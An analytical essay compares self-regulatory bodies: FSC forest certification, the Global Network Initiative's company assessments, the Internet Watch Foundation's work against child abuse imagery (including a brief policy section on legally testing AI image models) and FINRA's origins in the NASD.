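The cases against Danzer, Schweighofer and APRIL all began with complaints from campaign groups, not reports from certifiers. The Gujarat results would lead us to expect this, but the cases are a biased sample. Certifiers may catch many smaller breaches and make companies correct them without publicity. Some of the conduct also took place in forests that the FSC had not certified, where certifiers had no reason to look. Only random rechecks like those in Gujarat could show how often certifiers miss serious violations in certified forests.

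Another early case suggests the board can be slow to act even after outsiders bring it evidence. Global Witness (2014), a campaign group, had accused the Vietnam Rubber Group of clearing intact forest and taking Indigenous people's land in Cambodia and Laos. The FSC suspended the company's certification in November 2013, lifted the suspension the following June, and did not cut ties with the company until 2015.

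Greenpeace International, a founding member of the FSC, let its membership lapse in March 2018. It argued that the FSC applied its standards inconsistently and failed to protect forests where governments were weak. Greenpeace's departure removed a critic with a vote in the environmental chamber, although the group could still file and publicise complaints.

*Flatpåcked Forests*, published by Earthsight in June 2020, investigated timber from Ukraine's Carpathian mountains. It accused state forestry enterprises of illegal felling, including during a spring ban that protects breeding wildlife, and traced wood from the region to suppliers of the furniture retailer IKEA. The forests had FSC certificates. Much of the alleged illegality lay in the paperwork, since foresters may fell diseased trees under looser rules and can exaggerate the disease. An inspector who relies on the forester's documents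 will not notice this. Checking the trees themselves takes time in the forest, which the forester would have to pay for.

The FSC has responded to criticism of this kind mainly by adding checks on certifiers and on trade. It met certifiers and ASI in Beijing in 2025 to compare how they detect fraud. It has also expanded transaction verification, in which investigators compare the sales one company reports with the purchases its customers report. A certifier who sees only its own client's books can miss a mill that buys 100 cubic metres of certified wood and sells 300 as certified. In October 2025 members voted to study whether to require every certificate holder to use a digital system that tracks these volumes.

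Another tool, released in September 2025, lets forest managers add the boundaries of their certified land to a public map. Campaigners can compare these boundaries with satellite images. All these measures make a false report easier to catch, as the rechecks in Gujarat did, but companies can still choose their certifiers.

The FSC would take a commercial risk if it did so alone, because a company that finds its inspectors too strict can also move to another label. One competitor, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), endorses national schemes and is the largest forest certification scheme in the world. In March 2026 Friends of the Earth and RimbaWatch, a Malaysian research group, published findings that linked timber certified under PEFC's Malaysian scheme to deforestation and violations of Indigenous rights. In November *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing* (Speare-Cole,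 2026) reported that PEFC's British arm had removed sustainability claims from its website after Friends of the Earth complained to the UK's advertising regulator. The regulator could make PEFC more careful about what it promised shoppers, but the complaint did not change who inspects the forests or who pays the inspectors.

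## Can a body discipline its largest members? The Global Network Initiative

The FSC can cut ties with a large paper company and still have tens of thousands of certified firms. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) began in 2008 with three companies, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, the same number that planned to found SAFA. Losing one of them would have hurt the GNI far more than the company. In four completed rounds of assessment, the GNI's board has reached 30 verdicts on member companies, all favourable.

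### Why three rivals joined forces

In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a New York website his notes on a government order telling newspapers how to handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo's Chinese business gave the authorities records that tied the account to Shi, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

In February 2006 a House subcommittee questioned Yahoo about the case. It also questioned Microsoft, which had removed a Chinese journalist's blog, and Google, which had just opened a censored search engine in China. Yahoo's general counsel testified that the company had not known what the police were investigating, but a copy of the police request that surfaced in 2007 mentioned state secrets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee called Yahoo back that November, and its chairman, Tom Lantos, told the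 executives that "morally you are pygmies". Yahoo settled with the prisoners' families a week later. A House bill, the Global Online Freedom Act, would have limited what US internet companies could do for governments that censor, but it never became law.

The three companies had meanwhile been negotiating a code with human rights groups, investors and academics, and they launched the GNI in October 2008. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, took part in the talks and later described them as long and delicate (EFF 2013).

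The GNI's Principles deal with governments that press companies to hand over users' data, remove content or restrict communications. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*, a company should obey local law but look for ways to avoid or reduce harm where that law falls short of international human rights standards. It might read a demand narrowly, ask whether officials had followed their own procedures, or challenge the demand in court. A member in Yahoo's position could therefore hand over a journalist's records and still follow the Principles, provided it had seriously tried to limit what it gave.

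### Money and votes

Companies pay annual fees that rise with their revenue, but they can first spend a year as observers for 30% of the full fee, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Join GNI*. The other members pay nominal dues. The GNI's total revenue in 2024 was $1.31 million, according to its *GNI Annual Report 2024*, and its funders that year included the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Dutch foreign ministry. It held net assets of $1.48 million, enough for about 13 months of spending.

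Google or Meta could easily pay that whole budget, so neither would leave to save on dues. They have leverage because a code on government demands means much less without the companies that receive the most demands.

In 2024 the GNI also began charging companies for a service that arranges consultations with human rights groups and other interested parties. One customer was an international company operating in Myanmar. The service is a pilot, but it gives the GNI a reason to want companies as customers as well as members.

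The Global Network Initiative's board has six seats for companies, three for non-governmental organisations, two for academics, one for an investor and one for the independent chair, who also votes. Under its charter, expelling a company, finding it compliant and placing it under special review all require the votes of two thirds of the board and half of each group. That means nine votes, including at least three from company directors, so the other seven directors cannot make any of these decisions alone.

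The rule also lets two of the three directors from non-governmental organisations, or the single investor, stop the board from declaring a company compliant. But declaring a company non-compliant needs the same large majority, so a divided board would leave the company a member.

Meta, Google, Nokia, Orange and Microsoft were the five companies on the board in March 2026, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Board of Directors*. When a group has an empty seat, its other directors share that seat's vote, so the five companies could still cast six votes.

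### One assessment, step by step

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the procedure for the current round.

1. After a year of membership, the company reports to the board on itself. The board discusses the report but gives no verdict.
2. Every two to three years, the company chooses an assessor from those the GNI has accredited, of which there were 13 in 2024. It negotiates the price, pays the assessor and can add its own confidentiality terms to the contract.
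3. The company and the assessor agree on about eight cases to examine. The GNI suggests that four concern government demands, two on free expression and two on privacy, and that at least two show how the company checks for risks in advance. Non-company members can propose cases. If the company and assessor leave one out, the assessor must list it in the report and explain why.
4. The company may write the first draft of the answers and case studies. The assessor then verifies them, and must personally write the comments on each case and the recommendations.
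5. The company reads the draft twice. It can correct errors, suggest changes and remove confidential material.
6. A task force, drawn at random from the GNI's Accountability Committee, reads the report and questions the company and the assessor. It then proposes a verdict and may recommend improvements. The company can reject a recommendation if it explains why.
7. The board votes on the final verdict and recommendations.
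8. The GNI publishes the verdict in its annual report. Within six months the company must tell the public about the outcome, in whatever format it likes.

The company can withhold material from the assessor to protect legal privilege, users' privacy, contracts or its competitive position. The assessor must say in the report whether the information it received was enough and describe any gap that materially affected the work. At the meeting with the task force, the assessor may not reveal anything the report leaves out, and the task force may not ask for it. The people who judge the company therefore have less information than the assessor, who may have much less than the company.

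The GNI defends confidentiality on the grounds that companies would not discuss sensitive demands from named governments if the details might leak. This is plausible, because a government that learned of a company's resistance could punish its local staff. For the same reason, the public reports combine the cases and leave most of them anonymous. For 12 months after an assessment, the assessor may not take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it. This reduces the temptation to go easy on a company in the hope of later work, though the company still chooses and pays its assessor, as forest owners do under the FSC.

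### What a company has to do to pass

The board asks whether the company is trying in "good faith" to put the Principles into practice and whether it shows "improvement over time". Because "good faith" concerns intentions, a company can pass even if its efforts failed to protect a particular user. "Improvement over time" compares the company with its own past, not with a minimum that every member must reach. The board also considers each company's size, business model and markets.

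There are good reasons for this flexibility. A phone company with masts and employees in an authoritarian country cannot refuse a government order as easily as a search engine run from California. A fixed pass mark would either exclude the phone company, which probably needs outside advice most, or be too easy for the search engine.

But it is hard to describe a company that would fail. Persistent refusal to take part would presumably count, and lying to the assessor might too. A missing safeguard usually leads to a recommendation. For example, the GNI's guidelines call for a human rights function led by a senior executive, and the toolkit asks whether a company has one. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) reports that in the latest round Zoom was praised for how it handled government requests and advised to set up such a dedicated function.

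The sample is also small, with eight cases representing the thousands of demands a large company receives each year. The GNI acknowledges that it cannot tell whether a company acted properly every time.

### The record so far

According to EFF, the three founders first reported on themselves, and outside assessors then examined them in 2011 and 2012. In January 2014, the GNI published the first of its current series of public reports, which also covered individual cases.

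| Cycle | Companies assessed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 3: Google, Microsoft, Yahoo | All compliant |
| 2015/16 | 5: the three founders, Facebook, LinkedIn | All compliant |
| 2018/19 | 11 | All making good-faith efforts |
| 2021/22 | 11 | All making good-faith efforts |
| 2024–26, unfinished | 6 in 2025, with others in 2026 | Praise and recommendations for the six; the GNI will report on the others in 2027 |

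The board has not found any company non-compliant in a completed cycle, but it did examine the companies before approving them. The 2021/22 assessments involved 114 interviews and 88 cases, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023), and each company received recommendations along with its verdict.

The table also leaves out companies that never completed an assessment or did not return for the next one. EFF's 2013 letter named seven company members, and three of them, Evoca, Procera and Websense, do not appear in any completed cycle. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles* lists Millicom and Telefónica among the 11 companies in the 2018/19 cycle, but neither was in the next. BT and Vodafone passed in 2021/22 and were not on the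 GNI's list for the current cycle. Companies merge, cut costs and change their business, so these absences don't show that any of them left to escape a bad verdict. But a company that expected one could leave quietly beforehand, and the record would still show only passes.

### Two departures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed that the agency was collecting data from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and others under secret orders. The orders barred the companies from describing what they had done, even to the human rights groups that sat with them on the GNI's board.

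EFF resigned on 10 October 2013, saying it could no longer put its name to joint statements when company members were not free to share crucial information about US surveillance. It did not accuse the companies of bad faith, but it doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover weaknesses that a government had secretly created.

The GNI treated this as a problem with the law. Three weeks after EFF left, it applauded a letter in which six technology companies, four of them GNI members, asked the Senate for more transparency and oversight. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013) added that reform should also protect people outside the United States. Legal reform was a reasonable aim, but it could not make the coming assessments more complete. In January 2014 the GNI declared the three founding companies compliant. Its *Public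 report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that claims of attorney-client privilege and other concerns had limited what assessors could see.

Other rights groups still welcomed the result. Access Now called it a step forward in *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. Human Rights First, which had helped establish the GNI, praised the three companies for submitting to a credible, independent review.

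The other well-known member to leave was New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which left the GNI in early 2016 and announced its decision in *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (Labowitz and Posner, 2016). The centre's co-director, Michael Posner, had been close to the GNI's origins as leader of Human Rights First. The centre generally urges industries to adopt standards that outsiders can use to measure companies, and a test of good faith is hard to use in that way.

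The GNI has kept that test but changed who applies it. Until 2024 only board members could take part in the assessments. After a long review, the board opened them to any member who trains for the work and signs a confidentiality agreement. Campaigners from countries where the demands arise can now question a company directly, but the same limits apply to what they may ask and repeat.

Those limits make a resignation unusually informative. A director who thinks the board has been too lenient with a company cannot publish the evidence or even mention the discussion, so resigning is one of the few ways to object publicly. But the effect fades, because the members who remain are the ones most willing to accept the arrangement.

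There have been few recent signs of this kind. *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026) puts the GNI's membership at 106 in 2024 and 125 a year later, including 19 newcomers. Of the 18 members that joined in 2024, none was a company and eleven were non-governmental organisations, which suggests that campaigners find membership useful. However, they may value it mainly for contacts and information, and the GNI paid for 37 members to travel to meetings that year. Growth is therefore weak evidence of whether newcomers trust the verdicts.

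### Peer pressure, or a test that nobody can fail

A perfect record could mean that confidential peer pressure works. A company that joins knows it will have to explain some of its hardest decisions to competitors, investors and campaigners, so one that meant to ignore the Principles would have little reason to sign up. The observer year and the self-report also give newcomers time to correct faults before anyone votes. Under the current rules, a favourable verdict needs support from at least two of the three directors from non-governmental organisations, who have no obvious reason to protect Google or Meta.

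The companies have built much of what the GNI asks for. Anjum reports that Verizon's lawyers review high-risk demands from foreign police, and that Meta's staff can take human rights concerns up to the chief executive. Large companies have other reasons to do this, including the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the biggest platforms to assess their risks and submit to audits. Google has added its work under the Act to risk procedures that GNI membership helped to shape.

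But the record would look the same if directors never seriously considered failing anyone. If the board failed Google and it left, campaigners would lose the meetings in which they can question the company, and users would gain nothing. A director with doubts might well prefer a strongly worded recommendation. Google would not need to threaten to leave, since everyone on the board would already know the consequences. Small members have much less of this protection, but the board has not failed a small company either.

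The GNI also lacks a complaints procedure like the one that exposed the worst offenders at the FSC, where campaign groups filed complaints and the board had to respond. The GNI's charter promises one, but until it exists the GNI forwards complaints to the company concerned, even when a user alleges that the company wrongly gave her emails to the police. Campaigners inside the GNI who hear of such a case can propose it for assessment.

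In October 2016, a few months after the GNI published its finding that Yahoo was compliant, Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email on behalf of US intelligence. Yahoo called the report misleading. The episode supports EFF's argument that a favourable verdict reveals little about what a company does under orders it cannot disclose. It is not evidence that the board was lenient, because Yahoo could not lawfully have told its assessor about a secret order.

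The GNI could answer much of this question without disclosing any individual case. Assessors already report whether a company has followed the recommendations from its previous assessment. If the GNI published these findings for each company, outsiders could see whether members made costly changes or received the same advice every few years and passed anyway. It could also publish how often the task force and the board disagreed, and how many companies had to take corrective steps. A run of narrow votes would suggest that companies had a real chance of failing.

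Checking the assessments would need something like the rechecks in Gujarat. The GNI could pay a second assessor, not chosen by the company, to re-examine a random sample of cases with the same access as the first. Close agreement would make the original reports more credible. To learn whether membership changes behaviour, researchers could compare how often members and similar non-members reject government demands, before and after the members joined, using the figures that many companies publish. As with forests, they would have to allow for the possibility that careful companies were the ones that joined.

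The GNI will soon have a harder case to judge. AppLogic Networks became a full member in November 2026 after a year as an observer, according to *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency* (Legorreta, 2026). The company makes equipment for managing internet traffic. It was previously called Sandvine and had merged with Procera, one of the members on EFF's 2013 list. In February 2024 the US government restricted exports to Sandvine, saying Egypt had used the company's products for mass web monitoring and censorship. The government lifted the restrictions that October, after the company had begun to withdraw from dozens of countries.

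AppLogic will have to report on itself before an outside assessor examines it, so a verdict is probably some years away. A finding of non-compliance would prove that a member can fail, but not that the board could reach the same finding against Google, whose departure would harm the GNI far more.

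## Does it work when industry and public want the same result? The Internet Watch Foundation

The GNI asks its companies to take a risk whenever they resist a government's demand. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) asks much less of its members, because no reputable internet company wants to host images of child sexual abuse.

### Founded under threat of prosecution

In August 1996 Ian Taylor, Britain's science and technology minister, warned internet providers that without self-regulation the police would "inevitably move to act against service providers", according to UPI's *Britain urges Internet clean-up* (1996). The same month London's Metropolitan Police wrote to more than 140 providers, asking them to block over 130 websites and newsgroups (public message boards where users could also post pictures). In the letter, quoted by the technology news service Newsbytes, the police hoped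 that self-regulation would make "an enforcement policy" unnecessary. They believed that a provider carrying indecent images of children might be publishing them, which was a crime under the Protection of Children Act 1978.

Many providers called this censorship. According to The Independent, they argued that closing the newsgroups would move the pictures to groups with less obvious names, where more children might see them. But Pipex, the largest provider, and BT had already stopped carrying the groups that seemed to exist only for illegal material. Sally Weatherall, a lawyer for Pipex and for the providers' trade association, told Newsbytes that they had done so for commercial and legal reasons, not moral ones.

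Within six weeks, the trade association, the London Internet Exchange and a new foundation started by Peter Dawe, a former chairman of Pipex, published a plan, *R3 Safety-Net* (1996). It proposed a hotline where the public could report illegal material, which providers would remove once the hotline had verified it. Dawe's charitable trust offered up to £500,000 to start the work. The three groups also said that if the industry agreed on reasonable precautions, a provider that took them could have a defence against a charge of knowingly letting people use its service to distribute child pornography.

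Dawe's foundation became the IWF, which took its first report by telephone on 21 October 1996, according to IWF (2016). Companies and the public may always have wanted the same result, but many providers did not act until the police made it legally risky to do nothing. That threat has also lasted longer than most because it rested on an existing criminal law rather than on legislators' continued interest.

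### What the members pay for

Anyone can report a suspected image to the IWF anonymously. An analyst then decides whether it is illegal under UK law. If the image is on a British server, the IWF consults the police and sends the hosting company a removal notice. If it is abroad, the IWF works with hotlines, police and hosting companies there.

Removing material hosted abroad can take time, so the IWF gives members a list of web addresses to block in the meantime. BT began using the list in 2004, in a filter called Cleanfeed. Since 2015 the IWF has also produced hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images its analysts have confirmed as illegal. A platform can calculate the hash of each new upload and reject any that match, without anyone looking at the picture again. The IWF has added hashes each year, and its *Our history* gives a total of about 3.2 million.

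The IWF assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed that 311,610 contained or led to child sexual abuse material, according to its *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*. The public, police, companies and other outsiders sent in 153,485 of the reports, and analysts acted on only 15% of those. Some pages had already gone, some reports were duplicates, and many showed adults made to look younger. A company that removed everything users reported would delete a lot of lawful material, so the analysts' judgement is worth paying for.

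Subscriptions are the IWF's main income, and the Internet Watch Foundation accounts for the year to March 2025 show where the rest came from.

| Source | Amount | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions from members | £4.86 million | 69% |
| Nominet, which runs the .uk domain registry | £795,000 | 11% |
| Home Office | £526,000 | 7% |
| Interest and dividends | £215,000 | 3% |
| Strategic partnerships | £211,000 | 3% |
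| Donations and gifts in kind | £172,000 | 2% |
| Oak Foundation | £153,000 | 2% |
| Other grants and project income | £115,000 | 2% |

Nominet is also part of the internet industry, so the industry's share of the funding is about 80%. The Home Office money pays for hashing images in a police database.

Childnet's early *Review of the IWF* urged the foundation to add child welfare representatives to its policy board and to keep a strong independent chair. Independent trustees now hold most of the seats. Members nominate representatives to a Funding Council, which elects the three industry trustees. One of them is also a vice-chair and sits on the three-person panel that runs the search for a new chair, so the industry has a say in choosing the chair but not a majority on the panel.

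### Why members rarely resist

Removing an illegal image costs a company very little, whereas the standards that companies fought at the FASB would have cut their reported profits. In 2025 the IWF sent 164 notices to hosting companies in Britain, and more than 88% of the pages came down within 24 hours, according to the IWF's *Geographic Insights*. The IWF had 210 members in March 2025, and they paid an average of about £23,000 each in subscriptions that year.

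A host would lose far more by refusing a takedown notice than by complying. Once it has received the notice, it can no longer say that it did not know about the image. It would risk prosecution and terrible publicity to keep a customer it does not want. No competitor could gain by being more lenient, because the law applies to everyone.

Every member also gains from the others' contributions. One company could not easily employ analysts to review this material full-time, and police could not let every company build its own collection of illegal images to compare with uploads. A shared hash list solves both problems and becomes more useful as it grows.

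### What happened in Britain, and elsewhere

The IWF's best-known result is the fall in Britain's share of the web pages it has confirmed as containing this material. That share was about 18% in 1996. It has stayed below 1% since 2003, according to the IWF's *100,000th milestone for internet charity* (2013). In 2025, British servers held 951 of the 310,437 pages the IWF confirmed, or 0.3%.

The 1996 figure is a weak baseline. The IWF took its first report in late October, so its own records can cover only about ten weeks of that year. People who reported to a new British hotline were also more likely to use British services.

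The total has since grown largely because the IWF changed how it works. Until 2014 its analysts could only respond to reports. Then they were allowed to search for the material themselves, and the pages the IWF helped to remove rose from 13,182 in 2013 to 31,266 in 2014, according to Childnet's *IWF Annual Report 2014*. By 2025 the analysts' own searches produced 92% of confirmed reports. When analysts find many more pages abroad, Britain's share falls even if the number of British pages stays the same.

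The number of pages hosted in Britain has not fallen steadily either. It rose from 287 in 2023 to 987 in 2024, mostly because of one website. Both numbers are still very small, and it is hard to believe that Britain would host so few pages if its companies routinely ignored notices.

IWF's *Fight against online child sexual abuse content being won* (2018) credits the industry's self-regulation for the result, citing a briefing by the think tank Demos. The police threat and the criminal law may deserve as much credit. The Dutch case suggests that a hotline is not enough without them. The Netherlands already had one in 1996, which the British proposers praised, yet Dutch servers held 29% of the pages the IWF confirmed in 2024. That share fell to 11% in 2025, which the IWF thinks was probably due to effective monitoring and faster removal. The Dutch hosting industry is also very large, so it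 was always likely to attract more of the material.

Much of the material has moved to servers abroad. Bulgaria's share rose from 9% to 28% in a year because of a few sites, and servers in the European Union held 63% of the 2025 total. Analysts report that offenders quickly move whole collections to another host after a removal. The IWF confirmed more reports in 2025 than in its first 20 years. That comparison exaggerates the growth of the crime, because the IWF can now search for the images itself, but it does show that Britain's success has not made them scarce. The IWF has come much closer to its members' goal of keeping the images off British servers than to the public's goal of ending the trade.

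### Companies outside, and messages no one can see

In 2024 offenders used 24 hosting companies in Britain, none of them IWF members, according to the IWF's *UK hosted child sexual abuse imagery*. Membership may make companies more careful, or careful companies may be the ones that join, as with certified forests. The IWF sent notices to the non-members too, and 87% of notices that year led to removal within a day. Non-members face the same legal risk as members, so the IWF can get results from companies over which it has no authority of its own.

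This works less well with companies set up to avoid responsibility. Analysts have found more hosts with a single owner, often overseas, who registers a British company, rents space on larger companies' servers abroad and closes the business after a year or two. Some of these owners earn money from each visit to a page, so removing illegal images reduces their income.

The IWF built Image Intercept, a free service that checks uploads against the hash list, for small platforms that are eligible to join but can't afford to. The Public Interest Registry, which manages the .org domain, pays for smaller domain registries to use other IWF services.

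Members have sometimes been reluctant to go further than the law required. In 2000 the provider Demon would not say whether it would drop more newsgroups (The Register, 2000). The government had sent in advisers in 1998 to propose improvements, and the Observer had suggested that self-regulation was failing. David Kerr, then the IWF's chief executive, replied that closing newsgroups would do little to protect children whose pictures were already online. His argument was reasonable, but it also suited providers that did not want to drop the groups. Providers were also slow to adopt the blocking list. According to Open Rights Group's *Internet Watch Foundation*, many were IWF members but only some used the list, though by 2009 filters based on it covered almost all British internet connections.

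The disagreement over end-to-end encryption is much harder to resolve. This encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it, which means the company carrying the message cannot check any pictures in it. Companies advertise this privacy as a feature. Journalists, dissidents and abuse victims rely on it, and it protects everyone from thieves.

The IWF wants services to check each picture on the user's device before encrypting it, and to block any that match the hash list. IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From* argues that apps already run other checks before encryption, for users' convenience. Opponents reply that a check for illegal images would be the first designed to act against the user. They fear that governments could later add other material to the list, and that users could not tell. The proposal would detect only known images, which limits the intrusion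 but would also miss new abuse. A shared interest does not settle the dispute, because companies would have to give up part of what they promise their customers.

The IWF cannot force encrypted services to adopt these checks, so it has called for a British law requiring private messaging services to detect the material. It has also campaigned for the EU's proposed Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which would give services a permanent legal basis for detection. This is good evidence against capture, since the IWF is publicly asking for rules that would bind the kind of companies that fund it. But the rules would also benefit the IWF, because a company that must check for known images needs a hash list. Its subscription income rose 9% in the year to March 2025, as Britain's new online safety law came into force.

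### Blocking too much

When a body's funders and the public both want illegal images gone, the body faces little pressure to avoid blocking lawful pages. A mistaken block barely affects members, but it harms the page's owner and readers, who have no seat on the board and may not know what happened. Outsiders cannot check the IWF's list of blocked pages for errors, because the IWF has to keep it secret to stop people using it to find the images.

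On 5 December 2008 the IWF added a Wikipedia article to the list. The article was about a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions. An analyst had judged the album's cover, which showed a naked child, potentially illegal, although the album had been on sale for decades. As a side effect of the block, filters sent British visitors to Wikipedia through a few shared internet addresses, so the site could no longer tell them apart. Its volunteers had to stop much of Britain from editing without an account, because they could not block one vandal without blocking thousands of others.

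The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, appealed. The IWF confirmed on appeal that the image was potentially illegal, but on 9 December its board removed the page from the list because the picture was so old and so widely available. The board admitted that the block had drawn more people to the image. The mistake occurred even though the analyst had correctly applied a clear legal definition. Nobody in the procedure had the job of asking whether a block would do more harm than good.

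The IWF reversed its decision in only four days, but Wikipedia had millions of readers and a foundation to speak for it. The owner of a small website might not have noticed the block, or might have been too frightened of the accusation to appeal.

In 2014 the IWF published a review by Lord Macdonald, a former director of public prosecutions, of whether its work complied with human rights law. He concluded that the IWF did a public job even though it was a private charity, so it had to respect human rights and courts could review its decisions. He recommended that it limit its work to child sexual abuse material, appoint a human rights expert to its board and let a retired judge decide appeals that it could not resolve. The IWF appointed a retired High Court judge to review disputed assessments. In 2017 it stopped taking reports of criminally obscene adult material. The test for obscenity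 depends heavily on opinion, so analysts had been more likely to act against something that a jury would have found lawful.

These changes answer much of the criticism, but people can appeal a block only if they know about it. Random checks of the list by an independent lawyer, like the rechecks in Gujarat, would also find errors that nobody had complained about.

### From self-regulation to Ofcom

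The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal material, and Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's codes call on some services to use hash matching to find known images. Ofcom can also issue technology notices, which can require a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse or terrorist material, and it reports on these notices every year.

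The law covers companies that did not join the IWF voluntarily. In November 2026 Ofcom extended its protections to more sites, after working closely with the IWF. But Ofcom's hash-matching measures apply only where they are technically feasible, and the IWF fears that encrypted services will use this condition to avoid them. The IWF has asked Ofcom to review the condition regularly, and its trustees have asked Ofcom and the government to be more ambitious generally.

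The IWF was still needed after Parliament legislated. Its membership grew slightly, and it now supplies tools that help companies meet a legal duty. The industry founded it partly to avoid regulation, but nearly 30 years later it provides some of the expertise needed for regulation. It could make that change because its value to members had never depended on preventing legislation.

### Permission to test AI models

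Offenders have begun to use AI to make new abuse images, including pictures of real children. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In October 2026 it announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Offenders often train an ordinary image model further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child.

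British law made it difficult to find out how easily a model could generate images of child sexual abuse. Creating such an image was illegal for any purpose, so a tester who got past a model's safeguards would have committed a crime. Most companies therefore relied on indirect tests, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, an article by the government's AI Security Institute.

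The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, gives authorised testers a legal defence. Ministers can decide who qualifies, and the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The defence also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained in a letter to another peer. AISI and the Home Office agreed to consult child safety groups, police, companies and academics on the conditions for testing, which are meant to prevent leaks and protect testers' wellbeing.

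The Act also makes it a crime to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimised to produce this material, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. According to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets people who adapt a model for this purpose, not the developer of the original model.

The IWF welcomed the testing defence when the government proposed it in November 2025, but some campaigners wanted more, as the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported. The defence allows testing but does not require it, so a developer can avoid finding problems by leaving its model untested. It also does not give testers the power to delay a release, as some American proposals for pre-release review would.

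Testing before release also has a technical limit. AISI points out that offenders can alter a model after release, especially if its weights are public and they can run it on their own computers. A model that refuses every request in a test may still produce illegal images after someone retrains it, so a useful test would also have to measure how easily an offender could remove the safeguards.

If the IWF starts testing image models, developers that pay it a subscription could have a reason to dispute its findings, which hosting companies have rarely had. Removing an illegal image takes a hosting company minutes, but fixing a model could take a developer months, and a competitor might release its own model first. The legal definition of an illegal image would limit these disputes, but developers could still argue over how many failed safeguards are too many and how hard a tester should try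 to break them.

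## Does supervision by the state cure the problem? The brokers' regulator

A company can leave the IWF by cancelling its subscription, but a US brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to deal in securities with the public. The SEC supervises FINRA. Hassabis took this arrangement as his model for an AI regulator, and Thomas built his plan on it. Both rely on a supervisor to stop the largest members from getting their way.

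### How FINRA works

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them. In 2025 regulatory fees brought in $991 million, or 60% of its operating revenue, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). These are mainly charges on a firm's trading, income, staff and branch offices. A firm may pay anywhere from a few thousand dollars a year to tens of millions, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra*, which drew on 2016 figures. The SEC publishes any new fee for comment, so firms can object.

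Public members do not always hold a majority of the board, because the number of public seats can vary. After the July 2026 elections they held 11 of 22 seats, according to FINRA's list. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, and the board appoints the other three. The chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial.

The public governors include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley and two former heads of the SEC division that oversees trading. The ban on business ties with brokers does not cover their past careers, although Allen and Ramanna found that FASB members' careers affected what they proposed.

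A FINRA rule has the force of law once the SEC approves it. FINRA's examiners check whether firms follow it. In 2025 they carried out 970 routine examinations, choosing firms by risk, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific cause. If they find a serious breach, FINRA's enforcement department can bring a case before a panel led by a FINRA hearing officer. The panel can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, or suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court.

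Only the party that FINRA has punished can appeal. When FINRA decides not to pursue a firm, the SEC has to discover the decision through its own inspections of FINRA. Appeals therefore protect brokers from a harsh regulator much better than they protect investors from a lenient one.

### When the dealers ran the regulator

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), began in 1939 under a law Congress passed in 1938. Its job was to police "over-the-counter" trading, in which dealers buy and sell shares directly instead of on an exchange. In 1971 it set up Nasdaq, an electronic market for these shares. The NASD both owned and regulated Nasdaq.

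On Nasdaq, competing dealers called market makers each quoted a price at which they would buy a share and a higher one at which they would sell. In an example from the SEC's 1996 report on the NASD, one dealer will buy at $20 and sell at $20¾, a second will buy at $20¼ and sell at $21, and a third will buy at $20½ and sell at $21¼. An investor can therefore sell for at most $20½, to the third dealer, and buy for at least $20¾, from the first. The gap between these prices, the inside spread, is 25 cents a share, so an investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $250.

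Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents, so the third dealer could have offered $20⅝ and halved the gap. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price that ended in an odd number of eighths. Without those prices the spread could not fall below 25 cents. Christie and Schultz found that trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, and asked whether dealers were implicitly colluding.

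Richard Ketchum, the NASD's chief operating officer, called the study "irresponsible" and "slanderous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994). He did not dispute the spreads, but said dealers had legitimate reasons for them because many Nasdaq shares were volatile and thinly traded. Ketchum later became FINRA's chief executive.

*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* offers a more careful defence. It argues that the way brokers routed orders, together with the economic characteristics of each share, explains the missing prices without collusion. A broker often sent its customers' orders to a favoured dealer, who matched the best price on the screen even when quoting a worse one. A dealer who narrowed the spread might therefore win few extra orders.

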